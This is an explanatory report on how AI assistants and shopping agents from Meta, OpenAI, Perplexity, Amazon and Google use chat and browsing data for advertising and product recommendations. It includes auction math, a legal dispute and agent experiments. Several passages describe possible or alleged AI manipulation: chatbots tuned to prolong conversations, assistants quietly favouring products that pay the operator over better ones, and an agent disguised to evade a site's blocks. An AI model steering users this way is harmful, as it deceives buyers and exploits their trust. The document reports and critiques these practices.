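Meta also says it doesn't show people ads based on conversations about topics such as religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs and trade union membership. In the announcement, it didn't promise the same for recommended posts and reels. It also didn't explain how its software decides whether a conversation is about one of these topics. For example, someone who asks for low-salt recipes may have high blood pressure or may just like cooking.

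### More precise persuasion

The details that help a company find a suitable product can also help it choose a sales argument. Suppose people hesitate over a pair of boots for one of five equally common reasons, such as the price or a fear of blisters. Suppose also that an ad persuades 10% of the readers whose reason it addresses and 2% of the others. An advertiser who picks a reason at random persuades 3.6% of readers. If chats let the advertiser pick the right reason 60% of the time, that rises to 6.8%, although the boots are the same.

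This can benefit the reader. Someone who worries about blisters may be glad to learn that the boots have a soft lining, provided it's true. But if a person's chats show that they buy things late at night when they feel lonely, an advertiser could time an ad for when they are least likely to resist it. Loneliness and debt are not among the excluded topics Meta named, though it gave those topics as examples and the full list may be longer.

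Meta gave no figures for how much chats improve its recommendations or make its ads more effective. The AdLlama experiment, in which Meta trained an ad-writing model on clicks, is related evidence, but it measured the benefit of learning what works on audiences in general. To measure the effect of chat data, Meta could randomly exclude some users' conversations from its advertising system and compare what the two groups bought, returned and later regretted buying. Comparing purchases alone wouldn't be enough, because more relevant ads and more manipulative ads would both increase them.

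Using chats for advertising could also change the assistant. In a Fortune article on Meta's announcement, Roytburg (2025) reported an expert's prediction that the next step would be to design bots that keep people talking. Meta announced only a change to recommendations and ads, but it does have an incentive to make chats longer. The chatbot company Chai had already shown that software can do this by choosing among a model's drafts.

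An advertiser gains more when people come back to an assistant with new subjects than when they keep discussing the same one. One question about boots is enough to advertise boots to someone, and the fortieth message about them adds little to the profile. A company optimising an assistant for advertising data would therefore want it to be pleasant to confide in and quick to suggest other topics, not simply to make every conversation longer. Users could find this harder to notice than a bot that tries to stop them leaving.

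### What Atlas and Comet remember

A browser lets a company learn about a user even if they never ask the assistant anything. Axios' *What to know about Atlas, OpenAI's new web browser* (2025) pointed out that people were already sharing some of their most sensitive thoughts with ChatGPT, and that browsing with an AI present greatly expanded this sharing.

OpenAI's browser could turn visited pages into "browser memories", but only if the user opted in, according to *ChatGPT Atlas*, an OpenAI help page on data controls. OpenAI's servers summarised each page and applied filters designed to keep out bank details, identity numbers, medical records and similar data. The company blocked summaries on certain sensitive sites, such as adult ones. It deleted the page content immediately after summarising it, and deleted the summary within seven days.

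The memories had no such time limit. OpenAI's examples included a note that the user regularly visited two named websites to shop for speciality tea, and another that they were planning a trip to Big Sur, on the Californian coast. OpenAI said the memories were meant to improve responses and suggestions, but an advertiser would need little more than these notes to decide whom to target.

Perplexity builds its memories mainly from what people ask. According to Perplexity's *Memory*, someone who often asks for Italian restaurants may get Italian suggestions later. Perplexity says it has taken steps to keep out health and financial information, but warns that the system favours subjects that come up often. Daily questions about an illness would provide that kind of repetition. Perplexity cites any memory it uses among an answer's sources, so users can see what influenced the answer and delete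 the memory. Facebook doesn't show a comparable list with each post.

The two companies' main controls differed as follows.

| | Atlas | Comet and Perplexity accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Memories | Off until the user opted in | Users can turn off memory and search history separately |
| Where processing happened | OpenAI's servers, or the user's own computer on macOS 26 | Partly on the device; some context goes to Perplexity's servers when the assistant does a task |
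| Control over single sites | Users could hide a page from ChatGPT | Users can stop the assistant from doing tasks on a site |
| Training AI models | Off by default for browsed pages | On by default for Free, Pro and Max accounts |
| Removing data | Deleting browsing history deleted the related memories | Users can delete memories, but not data already collected for training |

The training defaults are the largest difference, though OpenAI could train on some pages viewed in Atlas even with the separate setting for browsed content off. If a user had turned on training for ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI could also train on pages they attached to a question in Atlas and on browser memories used in a chat. Atlas also sent diagnostic logs by default, which could include publicly known web addresses, but OpenAI said it didn't use these logs to train the model.

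A help article credited to Perplexity Support describes the default for Perplexity accounts in general and doesn't mention Comet. The default presumably covers questions to Comet's assistant, but it is less clear whether it covers every page a person visits. Opting out affects only data collected afterwards, so users who find the setting after a year can't withdraw that year's data.

Comet's controls are more visible. TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot* describes a panel on the home page where users can adjust the assistant's access to their history and open tabs. The article also carried a sponsored offer for the browser. Comet keeps passwords and card details on the device and blocks ads and trackers by default. Perplexity presented the changes as "privacy by default", according to Digital Watch's *Comet browser update puts privacy in users’ hands*.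 The phrase fits the tracker blocking, but not a training setting that stays on until the user turns it off. The two Comet users who sued Perplexity also dispute whether switching off collection in the browser worked.

Deleting a profile can be harder than stopping its growth. After Atlas closed, OpenAI warned in *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* that deleting ChatGPT chats would not delete browser memories, and that people shouldn't assume uninstalling the browser would either. Former users can send requests about this data through OpenAI's Privacy Portal. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* lists a ChatGPT extension for Google's Chrome browser as one of the replacements, so people can use the assistant without switching to an OpenAI browser.

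### Perplexity's advertising plans and retreat

On the TBPN podcast in April 2025, before Comet's release, Srinivas said one reason for building a browser was to "get data even outside the app to better understand you", as quoted in Engadget's *Perplexity is building a browser in part to collect customer data*. Perplexity planned to use this data to build a better user profile, and might show some ads in its Discover feed. According to Futurism, he thought users might trust sponsored content if it was personal enough, and that brands would then pay much more for it.

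Srinivas objected after news outlets reported that the browser would track everything people did in order to sell ads. On 24 April he wrote that the hosts had asked a hypothetical question about how ads could work in AI products, according to The Tech Outlook's *Perplexity CEO, Aravind Srinivas clarifies on reports*. He argued that an assistant needed memory and personalisation with or without ads, and promised that every user could decline personalisation. Beebom's *Perplexity’s Upcoming Browser Plans to Track Your Entire Digital Life* reported that he described three options: no memory, memory without ads, and memory with ads. He ruled out the third for the foreseeable future.

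Srinivas's clarification is convincing about the ads, which he had introduced with a "maybe", but less so about the data, because he had given data collection as a reason for building the browser and described the user profile as a plan. If, as he later argued, any good assistant needs memory, Perplexity would collect much of the information an advertiser wants even if it never sold an ad.

Perplexity had begun testing ads in 2024 and already had some when he spoke. According to EMARKETER, the company hired an advertising chief in late 2024, who left within nine months. In October 2025 it stopped accepting new advertisers while struggling to make money from AI search. It began phasing out ads late that year, and its executives explained the decision to the Financial Times in February 2026.

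heise online's *Fear of losing trust* quotes one of them as saying that users must believe they are getting the best possible answer to keep using the product and pay for it, but that ads make them "doubt everything". By then most of Perplexity's revenue came from subscriptions, which cost $20 to $200 a month, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine, calling itself an "accuracy business"*.

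The explanation is plausible. EMARKETER cites an Ipsos survey in which 63% of American adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less, and fewer than a quarter said the opposite. But survey answers may not match behaviour, and Perplexity's advertising business was failing, which gave it a second reason to drop ads. If the ads had made a lot of money, Perplexity might have tolerated more doubt from users.

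Perplexity's retreat from advertising may not last. The executives said they had no plans to pursue advertising further, but TechCentral.ie's *Perplexity temporarily halts ads over trust concerns* (2026) described the halt as temporary. Perplexity could resume advertising without collecting new data, because it would still have the memories it needs for better answers. Users who accepted memory when there were no ads might then have to check their settings again.

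Chats could also reach advertisers through other companies. Bloomberg's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) reported on a proposed class action, filed on 31 March 2026, alleging that trackers on Perplexity's home page gave Meta and Google full access to people's conversations with its search engine, and that the two companies could use those conversations to target ads. In its help article, Perplexity says that it doesn't sell data and shares it only with trusted service providers or when the law requires it. If the complaint is right, a company that drops its own ads can still supply data to other companies' advertising systems.

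### Pulse, a feed with an end

Five days before it released Sora, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Pulse, a feed of limited length. Pulse researched topics overnight and presented the results as cards the next morning, at first only to subscribers of the expensive Pro plan. They received five to ten cards a day, according to Bloomberg's *ChatGPT Feature Offers Users a Personalized Daily Briefing* (2025). The message "That's all for today" appeared after the last card. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025) said the product was meant to work for users, "not to keep you scrolling".

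Pulse chose its topics from past chats, saved memories and users' feedback, plus news related to subjects they had explored. It could also read their Gmail and Google Calendar if they turned this on. Users could press a thumbs up or down, or ask for particular topics for the next day. College students who tried Pulse early told OpenAI that it became useful once they started saying what they wanted to see.

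An ending reduces the reward for making each item gripping. Suppose that after every item, a viewer continues with probability *q*. In an endless feed, the average number of items seen is

$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

and in a feed with *n* items it is

$$\frac{1-q^{\,n}}{1-q}$$

If *q* rises from 95% to 97%, the viewer of an endless feed sees 33 items on average instead of 20, a gain of 67%. In a feed of ten cards, the average rises only from 8.0 to 8.8, or 9%. The operator of a short feed therefore gains little by keeping the viewer longer, and has more reason to choose the ten cards well, because a poor card takes the place of a better one.

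The operator can still gain a lot from return visits. If people open the feed on 22 days a month instead of 20, total viewing rises by 10%, whether each visit is long or short. Return visits are also an engagement signal, so a finite feed that ranks its cards by how likely they are to bring people back is optimising for engagement. This may be a better objective than watch time, since people have little reason to return every morning to ten useless cards. But they may also return out of habit or fear of missing something.

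Pulse had several features that encouraged people to return. Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Pulse to proactively write you morning briefs*, wrote that Pulse aimed to get people to check ChatGPT first thing in the morning, as they would social media. Its closing message listed the topics planned for the next day. Cards disappeared after a day unless the user saved them or asked a follow-up question. Users had to submit requests for the next day's cards by 10 pm, which gave them a reason to open the app in the evening too.

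All of this has an innocent explanation, since a daily briefing goes out of date and software that works overnight needs its instructions the evening before. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Pulse* lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and direct requests among the signals for choosing topics, but not return visits or the time spent on a card. The list may be incomplete, but it describes a system that relied heavily on what people said they wanted.

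A session could also continue after the cards ended, because each card invited follow-up questions. Bloomberg described the cards as possibly an excuse to start a chatbot conversation, which has no fixed length. A company that measured only time spent on the cards would miss most of the engagement that a successful card produced.

ChatGPT wrote each Pulse card for one reader, so engagement such as a thumbs up could also influence what it wrote the next day, without any retraining. The cards are a text version of the personalised content that Zuckerberg has described for Meta.

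If users had left ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting on, OpenAI could also train its models on any Pulse cards and conversations that became part of their chat history. Cards entered the history only when people saved them or asked about them, and the rest disappeared, so the training data would contain more of the cards that interested someone. The effect was probably small, because few people had Pulse and they accounted for a tiny share of ChatGPT's conversations. OpenAI also didn't say that it rewarded the model for starting conversations.

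OpenAI had hoped to offer Pulse to everyone, but it was still limited to Pro users when the company announced on the undated help page that it would retire the product within 14 days. It said it had learned that proactive features work best when they are personalised, lead to action and let the user steer them. It also cited "strong engagement" with the tasks it had added to Pulse as a sign that people valued a dedicated place for this kind of work. OpenAI didn't define engagement, which could mean that people completed useful tasks or only opened them often. The company used engagement to decide which product to keep, even if it never used engagement to rank Pulse's cards.

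Scheduled tasks replaced Pulse. A user can ask ChatGPT for a daily digest based on past chats and emails, covering things like bills, travel and appointments. The digest uses much the same personal data, but it now starts with the user's instruction. If someone asks for three items about bills and nothing else, a card about trail runs would be a mistake even if they were likely to open it.

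## Where payment enters a shopping assistant's choice

Once a shopping assistant has identified what someone wants, it still has to choose which products to mention and where to send the buyer. Sellers will pay to influence these choices. Depending on the assistant, they might pay for a place in the catalogue, a better position, an advertisement beside the answer or a completed sale.

### From request to checkout

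In *How OpenAI and Stripe's latest move could blow up online shopping* (2025), Goldman described the old routine of online shopping as search, scroll, cart and checkout. An assistant takes over most of the searching and scrolling. If someone asks for waterproof walking boots under $150, software turns the request into search terms and limits, then retrieves perhaps 200 candidates from web pages and merchants' catalogues. A ranker scores them, and a language model writes an answer about the highest-scoring few. The buyer then follows a link to a shop or pays inside the assistant.

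If the operator sells the questions that the assistant suggests, payment can influence the choice before the user types anything. For example, suggesting "Which boots have a recycled lining?" helps a brand that is the only one with such a lining, even if every later step is impartial.

At the retrieval step, an operator can charge sellers to include their products among the candidates, which is called paid inclusion. A boot outside that pool can't be chosen, however well it would suit the buyer. Merchants can also gain an advantage at this step without paying the operator, by supplying better data. OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how merchants send their promotions and product feeds, which are regularly updated lists of what they sell. Target, Sephora and Best Buy are among the retailers that have joined, and shops on the e-commerce platform Shopify are included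 automatically. OpenAI mentions no charge for this. A small shop outside these systems presumably depends on ChatGPT finding its web pages.

A seller's bid can raise a product's score in the ranking. The operator can also favour a product more subtly in the written answer, where a language model can call one boot "a favourite with hikers" and another "a basic choice" without changing their order or writing anything false. An operator could get such wording by adding an instruction to the model's prompt, which would not change what the model is optimised for, or by training the model to write descriptions that lead to sales, much as Meta trained its ad writer on clicks.

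A labelled ad beside the answer leaves the answer as it was but competes with it for the reader's attention.

At checkout, the operator can take a commission. Even if every seller pays the same percentage, the operator earns more on expensive items. A 5% commission is $4 on an $80 pair of boots and $7 on a $140 pair. An assistant that took the operator's commission into account would favour the more expensive boots, even though no seller had paid for special treatment.

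### How an ad auction ranks

When several advertisers want the same space, operators usually hold an automatic auction each time the space appears. A common method ranks the ads by

$$\text{score}=b\times p\times q$$

where *b* is the advertiser's bid for a click, *p* is the predicted probability that the user clicks, and *q* is a grade for quality or relevance. Multiplying the bid by the click probability estimates what a showing is worth to the operator, since a high bid earns nothing if nobody clicks.

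In an invented example, a meal-kit company bids $4 and has a predicted click rate of 2%, while a grocery service bids $3 and has a rate of 3%. Both have a quality grade of 1, so the meal kit scores 0.08 and the grocery service scores 0.09. The grocery service wins despite its lower bid.

In a second-price auction, the winner pays only enough to match the runner-up's score, so the grocery service pays 0.08 / 0.03, or about $2.67 a click. Bidders have less reason to bid below what a click is worth to them, because the winner's own bid doesn't set the price.

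If the operator lowers the grocery service's quality grade to 0.8, perhaps because its landing page is confusing, its score falls to 0.072 and the meal kit wins at $3.60 a click. The operator then earns about $72 per thousand showings instead of $80. A quality grade can therefore protect users but reduce the operator's revenue, and the operator decides how strict to be.

A third advertiser with a score of 0.085 would raise the grocery service's price to $2.83 and the operator's revenue to $85 per thousand showings. Users would see the same ad and spend no more time in the app. An assistant can therefore earn more from advertising by attracting more advertisers to each conversation, while a video feed with a fixed number of advertisers has to keep people watching.

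### Weighing the buyer against revenue

An auction only decides which ad appears in a space. A shopping agent could apply the same commercial reasoning to its own recommendation, by choosing the product with the highest value of

$$U+\lambda R$$

Here *U* is the benefit to the buyer, *R* is the operator's revenue, and λ (lambda) is the weight the operator gives its revenue. Suppose product A gives the buyer a benefit of 10 and earns the operator nothing, while product B gives a benefit of 7 and earns the operator 4. A scores 10 and B scores 7 + 4λ, so the agent chooses B when λ exceeds 0.75.

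If both quantities are in dollars, B creates more total value, $11 against $10. The operator could recommend B and pass $3.50 of its revenue to the buyer as a discount, which would leave both better off. Without the discount, the buyer loses $3 and probably doesn't know it.

A smaller λ can still change many purchases, because products are often nearly equal. If A's benefit were 7.1, the agent would switch at any λ above 0.025. The buyer's loss from a switch has a limit, however. The agent chooses B only if

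$$U_A-U_B\le\lambda\,(R_B-R_A)$$

With λ at 0.1 and a revenue difference of 4, the buyer can lose at most 0.4 on a purchase. That limit rises as the payments grow, and sellers who learn that payments improve their ranking have a reason to offer more. If A's seller also pays 4, A wins again at any λ. The buyer then gets the better product, but the seller may raise its price to recover the payment.

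An agent can also favour products whose sellers pay, even when λ is zero. It has to estimate *U*, and if it does so from past sales, it may overrate heavily advertised products. If that error raised B's estimated benefit from 7 to 11, the agent would choose B with no weight on revenue, and the operator could truthfully deny that payment entered the ranking formula.

### ChatGPT's unsponsored results

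When OpenAI introduced Instant Checkout, its *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) described product results as "organic and unsponsored" and ranked only by relevance to the user. Merchants paid a small fee on completed purchases, but OpenAI said the fee did not influence the results.

OpenAI said in the same announcement that when several merchants sold the same product, ChatGPT considered availability, price, quality, whether a merchant was the primary seller and whether it had Instant Checkout. Having Instant Checkout could therefore help a shop get the sale of a pair of boots, although OpenAI gave it no weight in choosing between different models of boot. OpenAI earned a fee only from merchants with the feature.

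OpenAI said it used this factor to improve the user's experience, and buying in a few taps is convenient. But the convenience came with a fee from the merchant, so an outsider couldn't tell which of the two was the reason for using the factor. OpenAI could have separated them by charging some merchants no fee and checking whether their position stayed the same. Buyers were still fairly well protected at this step, because anyone can compare the price of an identical boot at two shops.

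In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, Ben Thompson suggested that if ten retailers offered a product, OpenAI could prioritise those that used Instant Checkout and paid a little for it. Altman talked about advertising instead of confirming or rejecting this. When Thompson then proposed affiliate fees, which a shop pays for a sale that started elsewhere, Altman agreed that they seemed "a clear win".

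Altman also described a case in which OpenAI gave weight to its business partners' interests as well as the user's. It could have built apps in ChatGPT so that a search on the property site Zillow returned bare results on a screen that OpenAI controlled. He thought this might have been slightly more user-friendly but bad for the partner, so OpenAI let companies keep their names and their own screens. The decision was about design, and he gave no sign that it affected answers, but it shows that a company can knowingly accept a slightly lower *U* for the sake of its partners.

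Few merchants ever paid the checkout fee. OpenAI had announced that more than a million Shopify merchants would soon join. By early March 2026, only about a dozen were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. The article also cited a report by The Information that people were researching products in ChatGPT but not buying them there.

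OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. The same day, Walmart's Daniel Danker called it "a very temporary moment in time", Retail Insight Network reported. Altman had told Thompson that OpenAI might be wrong about in-app checkout, which some social networks had already abandoned.

OpenAI later said that Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts instead. Walmart replaced Instant Checkout with an app inside ChatGPT that links to a customer's Walmart account and takes Walmart payments. A shopper can now start with ChatGPT's product results and continue in Walmart's app, and the objective used to choose products can change when the shopper moves from one to the other.

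OpenAI earns no commission when people research products in ChatGPT but buy them elsewhere. It can earn money by showing ads during that research, and had already begun testing them.

### Advertising beside the answer

Fidji Simo set out five principles in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (16 January 2026). Advertising would support the company's mission, ads would not influence answers, conversations would stay private from advertisers, and users would have control. OpenAI would also not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and would put user trust and experience ahead of revenue.

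The test began in the United States on 9 February. OpenAI expanded it quickly, as its announcements and help pages record.

| | First test, February 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | United States | 89 |
| Advertisers | A small group | Over 100,000 have run campaigns |
| Plans with ads | Free and Go, the $8-a-month plan | Free and Go |
| Place | Below the answer | Below the answer; in tests, also while ChatGPT generates an image |
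| Choice between ads | The most relevant to the chat comes first | Relevance and the advertiser's bid, among other factors |

The last row records a change in how OpenAI describes the system. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) said that relevance alone decided which of several ads came first. *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, written for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" that aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. This objective is close to *U* + λ*R*, with the advertiser's value in place of the operator's revenue. OpenAI doesn't publish the weights.

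Advertisers can write a short hint about the conversations in which their product might be relevant, but they don't bid on exact keywords. *LLM Ads Explained* (2026) gives the limit for the hint as 280 characters. OpenAI's system compares the hint with the current chat and with the ad's text and landing page. If the user allows personalisation, the system can also draw on past chats, memories and earlier reactions to ads. Without personalisation, users still get ads based on the current conversation.

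OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it believes belong to under-18s, or place them near conversations about personal health, mental health or politics. Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, but not users' chats, and can measure conversions such as purchases on their own sites. According to *Ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for users, people can check why they got an ad, hide it or delete their advertising data. Free users can also turn ads off, but they then get fewer messages and tools.

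According to the help page, OpenAI keeps ads out of answers by running them on systems separate from the chat model. The model has no access to the ad a user has been shown unless the user selects "Ask ChatGPT". But the ad systems can use ChatGPT's replies to select an ad that fits the conversation.

Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reported that the advertising system uses a custom language model to interpret what the user wants over several messages, run the auctions and serve the sponsored placements. This model works towards OpenAI's advertising goals, but OpenAI says a different model writes the answers. To make the chat model optimise for ads too, OpenAI would have to give it information about the ads or train it on which answers led to clicks, and its promise of independent answers rules out both.

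In September 2026, OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, which let someone who clicks on an ad chat with an agent sponsored by the business, according to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*. The user can ask useful questions about the product, but is now talking to a seller's representative in the same app where they had been getting advice. The click and the label make this clear at first, but the user may forget it ten messages later. OpenAI is also looking for "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers, as quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). The label would be even more important in a format that blends in better.

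OpenAI's ad business is growing fast. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced on 31 August that ads were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. PYMNTS cited a Fortune report that OpenAI was on course for $2.5 billion in booked ad revenue in 2026. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so the August rate is about $1 a year per user, less than the $3 to $5 that OpenAI recommends as an advertiser's starting maximum bid for one click. These figures measure what advertisers pay OpenAI, not how much the ads added to sales or whether buyers were happy with their purchases.

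### What Amazon and Google control

Amazon runs the shop, the assistant and the advertising in the shop. Some products presumably earn Amazon more than others, so Alexa for Shopping can serve Amazon's interests without showing anything a customer would recognise as a paid ad. Amazon reports that the assistant has 400 million users. That figure shows wide reach, but it doesn't show whether people bought more or better things because of the assistant.

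Amazon also has a financial interest in ChatGPT. Forrester reported that Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership on 27 February 2026 that included a $50 billion Amazon investment in OpenAI. As a large shareholder and a retailer, Amazon has an obvious interest in what ChatGPT recommends, but its investment is not evidence that ChatGPT favours Amazon's products. The companies still compete for shoppers. In November, Perez's *ChatGPT’s new Wallet lets AI agents shop and check out for you* described Amazon as the largest retailer to ban AI agents.

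Google can add advertising to AI answers without recruiting new advertisers, whereas OpenAI had to recruit advertisers from scratch. *LLM Ads Explained* says that ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search, come from campaigns that businesses already run with Google. A boot maker that has advertised in ordinary search for years may therefore find its ads beside an AI answer without having planned for it.

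On 4 November 2026, Google also began letting people in Canada buy directly in AI Mode and the Gemini app, according to the Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy*. The first sellers include the clothing company lululemon and the pharmacy chain Shoppers Drug Mart. Customers pay through Google Pay, and the shop remains the formal seller. From 2027, Google plans to offer shops a simpler way to join through Merchant Center, where they already manage the offers that Google displays.

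Google can therefore act at the retrieval, advertising and payment steps of a single purchase. This gives it good data on which ads lead to sales, so it could rank ads by predicted purchases as well as clicks. The figure it has publicised, that 59% of Canadian shoppers planned to use AI tools for their holiday shopping, comes from its own survey and measures interest in AI shopping rather than completed sales.

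### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent can also shop on a site whose owner doesn't want it there. Perplexity's browser, Comet, can log in to a user's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon sued Perplexity over this in November 2025, accusing it of covertly accessing private customer accounts, creating security risks and ignoring repeated requests to stop, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*.

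Amazon also claimed that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents but later resumed it by disguising Comet's agent as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

Perplexity called the lawsuit a "bald attempt" to stop Amazon's customers from using Comet. It said Amazon objected to AI agents because they "don’t have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising Amazon bombards its users with".

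In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily barred Perplexity's Comet agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban. To win under the Act, Amazon must show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Comet needs a user's direction to shop on Amazon, so the court decided that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's servers.

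MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026) reported that the court also said a ban "would impair consumer choice". The court left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Amazon lost its injunction blocking Perplexity's shopping agent in a decision about a temporary ban and whether Amazon was likely to win under computer-access laws. The lawsuit can continue in the lower court. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, goes further than the decision in concluding that no statute lets retailers bar the agent traffic they now face. Shops can still try to block agents by technical means, as Amazon did with Meta's Muse. OpenAI's product depends on shops' cooperation, and the company has asked websites to avoid accidentally blocking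 agents that pay with ChatGPT Wallet.

Perplexity's remark about eyeballs explains why a shop might turn away an agent that buys things. As an invented example, suppose 100 human visits earn a shop $50, with $30 from ten sales and $20 from advertising. If agents make the visits and advertisers pay nothing for them, the shop needs about 17 sales to earn as much. Amazon's concern about software in customers' accounts could also be sincere, but a shop with a large advertising business would have a reason to resist agents even if they were perfectly secure.

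Perplexity's remark is less accurate about agents. An agent reads the page, where sponsored products may be the first results, though it doesn't notice a banner as a person does. Engineers can program it to discard sponsored products, treat them like any others, or take the "sponsored" label as a warning. Whether it skips the shop's ads depends on that choice and on how the model behaves in practice.

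An agent that skips paid placements moves the power to steer shoppers from the shop to the company that runs the agent. Sellers who used to pay Amazon for a prominent position would then have a reason to pay that company instead. Perplexity had stopped selling ads by the time of the appeal ruling, so Comet's users may well have gained from the change. The ruling treats the agent as the user's instrument in deciding who accessed Amazon, but it doesn't require the agent to put the user's interests first.

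Walmart allows agents under its own rules. In October 2026 it announced separate profiles for agents on customers' accounts. By default, each purchase needs approval, and there are optional spending limits, such as $50, $100 or $200. Agents can't see card details, and Walmart will block those that break its rules. These measures deal with the kind of security risk Amazon described, but they don't affect how an agent chooses a product.

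### From lost time to steered choice

The commission on a pair of boots is the same whether the buyer takes two minutes or forty to decide. A company whose assistant earns money from sales therefore has little reason to prolong a conversation and some reason to shorten it, since people who keep comparing may decide to buy nothing. The main risk for users is making a worse choice rather than wasting time.

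Advertising complicates this because OpenAI lets advertisers pay for views or for clicks. At a hypothetical price of $20 per thousand views, a conversation with four ads earns OpenAI 8 cents and one with eight earns 16 cents, so it earns more when longer conversations show more ads. An advertiser that pays per click benefits more when its ad appears as someone is ready to decide. OpenAI also lets advertisers who pay per click optimise their campaigns for purchases, which brings the ad system's target even closer to a sale.

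OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent therefore matters most for ads sold by the view. On the day OpenAI published its principles, the blogger Manton Reece (2026) doubted that such restraint would last, writing that once a company makes money from ads, "it’s hard not to optimize for more ads". OpenAI could keep its promise and still show more ads, for instance by encouraging people to start more conversations about things to buy. PYMNTS reported that ChatGPT's share of consumers' product research had already risen from 2% to 30% in two years.

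Altman argued that the need for trust keeps OpenAI honest. He told Thompson that if ChatGPT ever gave less than its best answer, trust in it would "fall precipitously", so "we have such an incentive not to do that". The argument has some force, because people can leave for a rival, and a shopping assistant known to favour products for payment would be of little use to users or advertisers. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that the ad test had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users seldom dismissed ads. It published no figures and didn't define the measures. A low dismissal rate could mean that people liked the ads or ignored them.

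Trust can discipline a company only if users find out when it lets them down. The buyer who gets product B, with a benefit of 7, has a decent pair of boots and no reason to complain. They never learn about A because the assistant didn't mention it. If buyers only notice benefits below 5, trust would protect them only from products worse than that. An operator could keep their trust while choosing the best-paying product with a benefit of at least 5, and would prefer one with a benefit of 5 and a payment of 6 to both A and B.

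*Do ads influence ChatGPT's answers?*, an article on an anonymous website, argues that outsiders can't audit OpenAI's claim that the answers are independent of ads, because users can see the sponsored box below an answer but not what shaped the answer. The site also summarises an essay by a woman who quit OpenAI over advertising. She worried that the business model would create pressure to compromise later, in a product people had confided in unusually openly, though she didn't accuse the current ads of being dishonest.

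Outsiders can do a partial audit. Free users can switch ads off, and temporary chats never show them, so a researcher could ask the same few hundred shopping questions with and without ads and compare the recommendations. A consistent tilt towards advertisers in the ad-supported answers would be strong evidence against OpenAI. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence in its favour, because the same chat model presumably writes both sets of answers, and a bias from its training would affect both and not show up in the comparison. To detect such a bias, the researcher would need independent ratings of the products, including the ones ChatGPT left out.

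Approval before payment doesn't solve the problem either. ChatGPT Wallet makes buyers check the merchant, the items and the total, which should catch a wrong size or an unexpected charge. But it gives them no way to judge the products that the agent rejected. The Polish article cites a survey by the identity company Okta in which only 31% of respondents would let an agent complete a purchase without a check. If OpenAI goes ahead with advance approval, an agent allowed to spend up to $150 on boots could choose any pair within that limit, and the buyer might not compare it with anything else before it arrives.

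## Experiments on sponsored products, AI agents and buyers

Outsiders can't see which products a deployed shopping assistant rejected, or what its operator told it to favour. Researchers can instead build their own shop, where they set the prices, decide which products are sponsored and write the assistant's instructions. They can then measure how a model or a person responds to sponsorship.

### Agents choosing from a page of products

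Perplexity said that Amazon objects to AI agents because they have no eyes to see its advertising. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents respond to sponsored products in a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. A model received a screenshot of the page and a request to buy something that would suit a typical person, with no budget or brand specified. The listings came from Amazon and covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The main tests compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

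In a real shop, a ranker puts popular products near the top, so their sales don't show how much the position helped. The researchers therefore created 500 random arrangements for each category. They also randomly varied prices, ratings and review counts, and randomly assigned three labels: "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" (the shop's own endorsement) and a warning that few items remained. Over many arrangements, each position and label falls on good and bad products about equally often, so if the model chooses products in one position more often, the position must be the cause.

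To separate the effects, the researchers gave each product *j* a score *U* and assumed that

$$P(j\text{ chosen})=\frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{8}e^{U_k}}$$

The score is the sum of contributions from position, labels, price, rating and reviews, plus a constant for the product itself. A contribution of β multiplies the product's odds of being chosen by *e* to the power β. For GPT-4.1, the "Sponsored" label contributed −0.248, which multiplies the odds by 0.78 and lowers a 10% chance of being chosen to 8.0%.

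| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Move from the bottom row to the top | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to the top row with a "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

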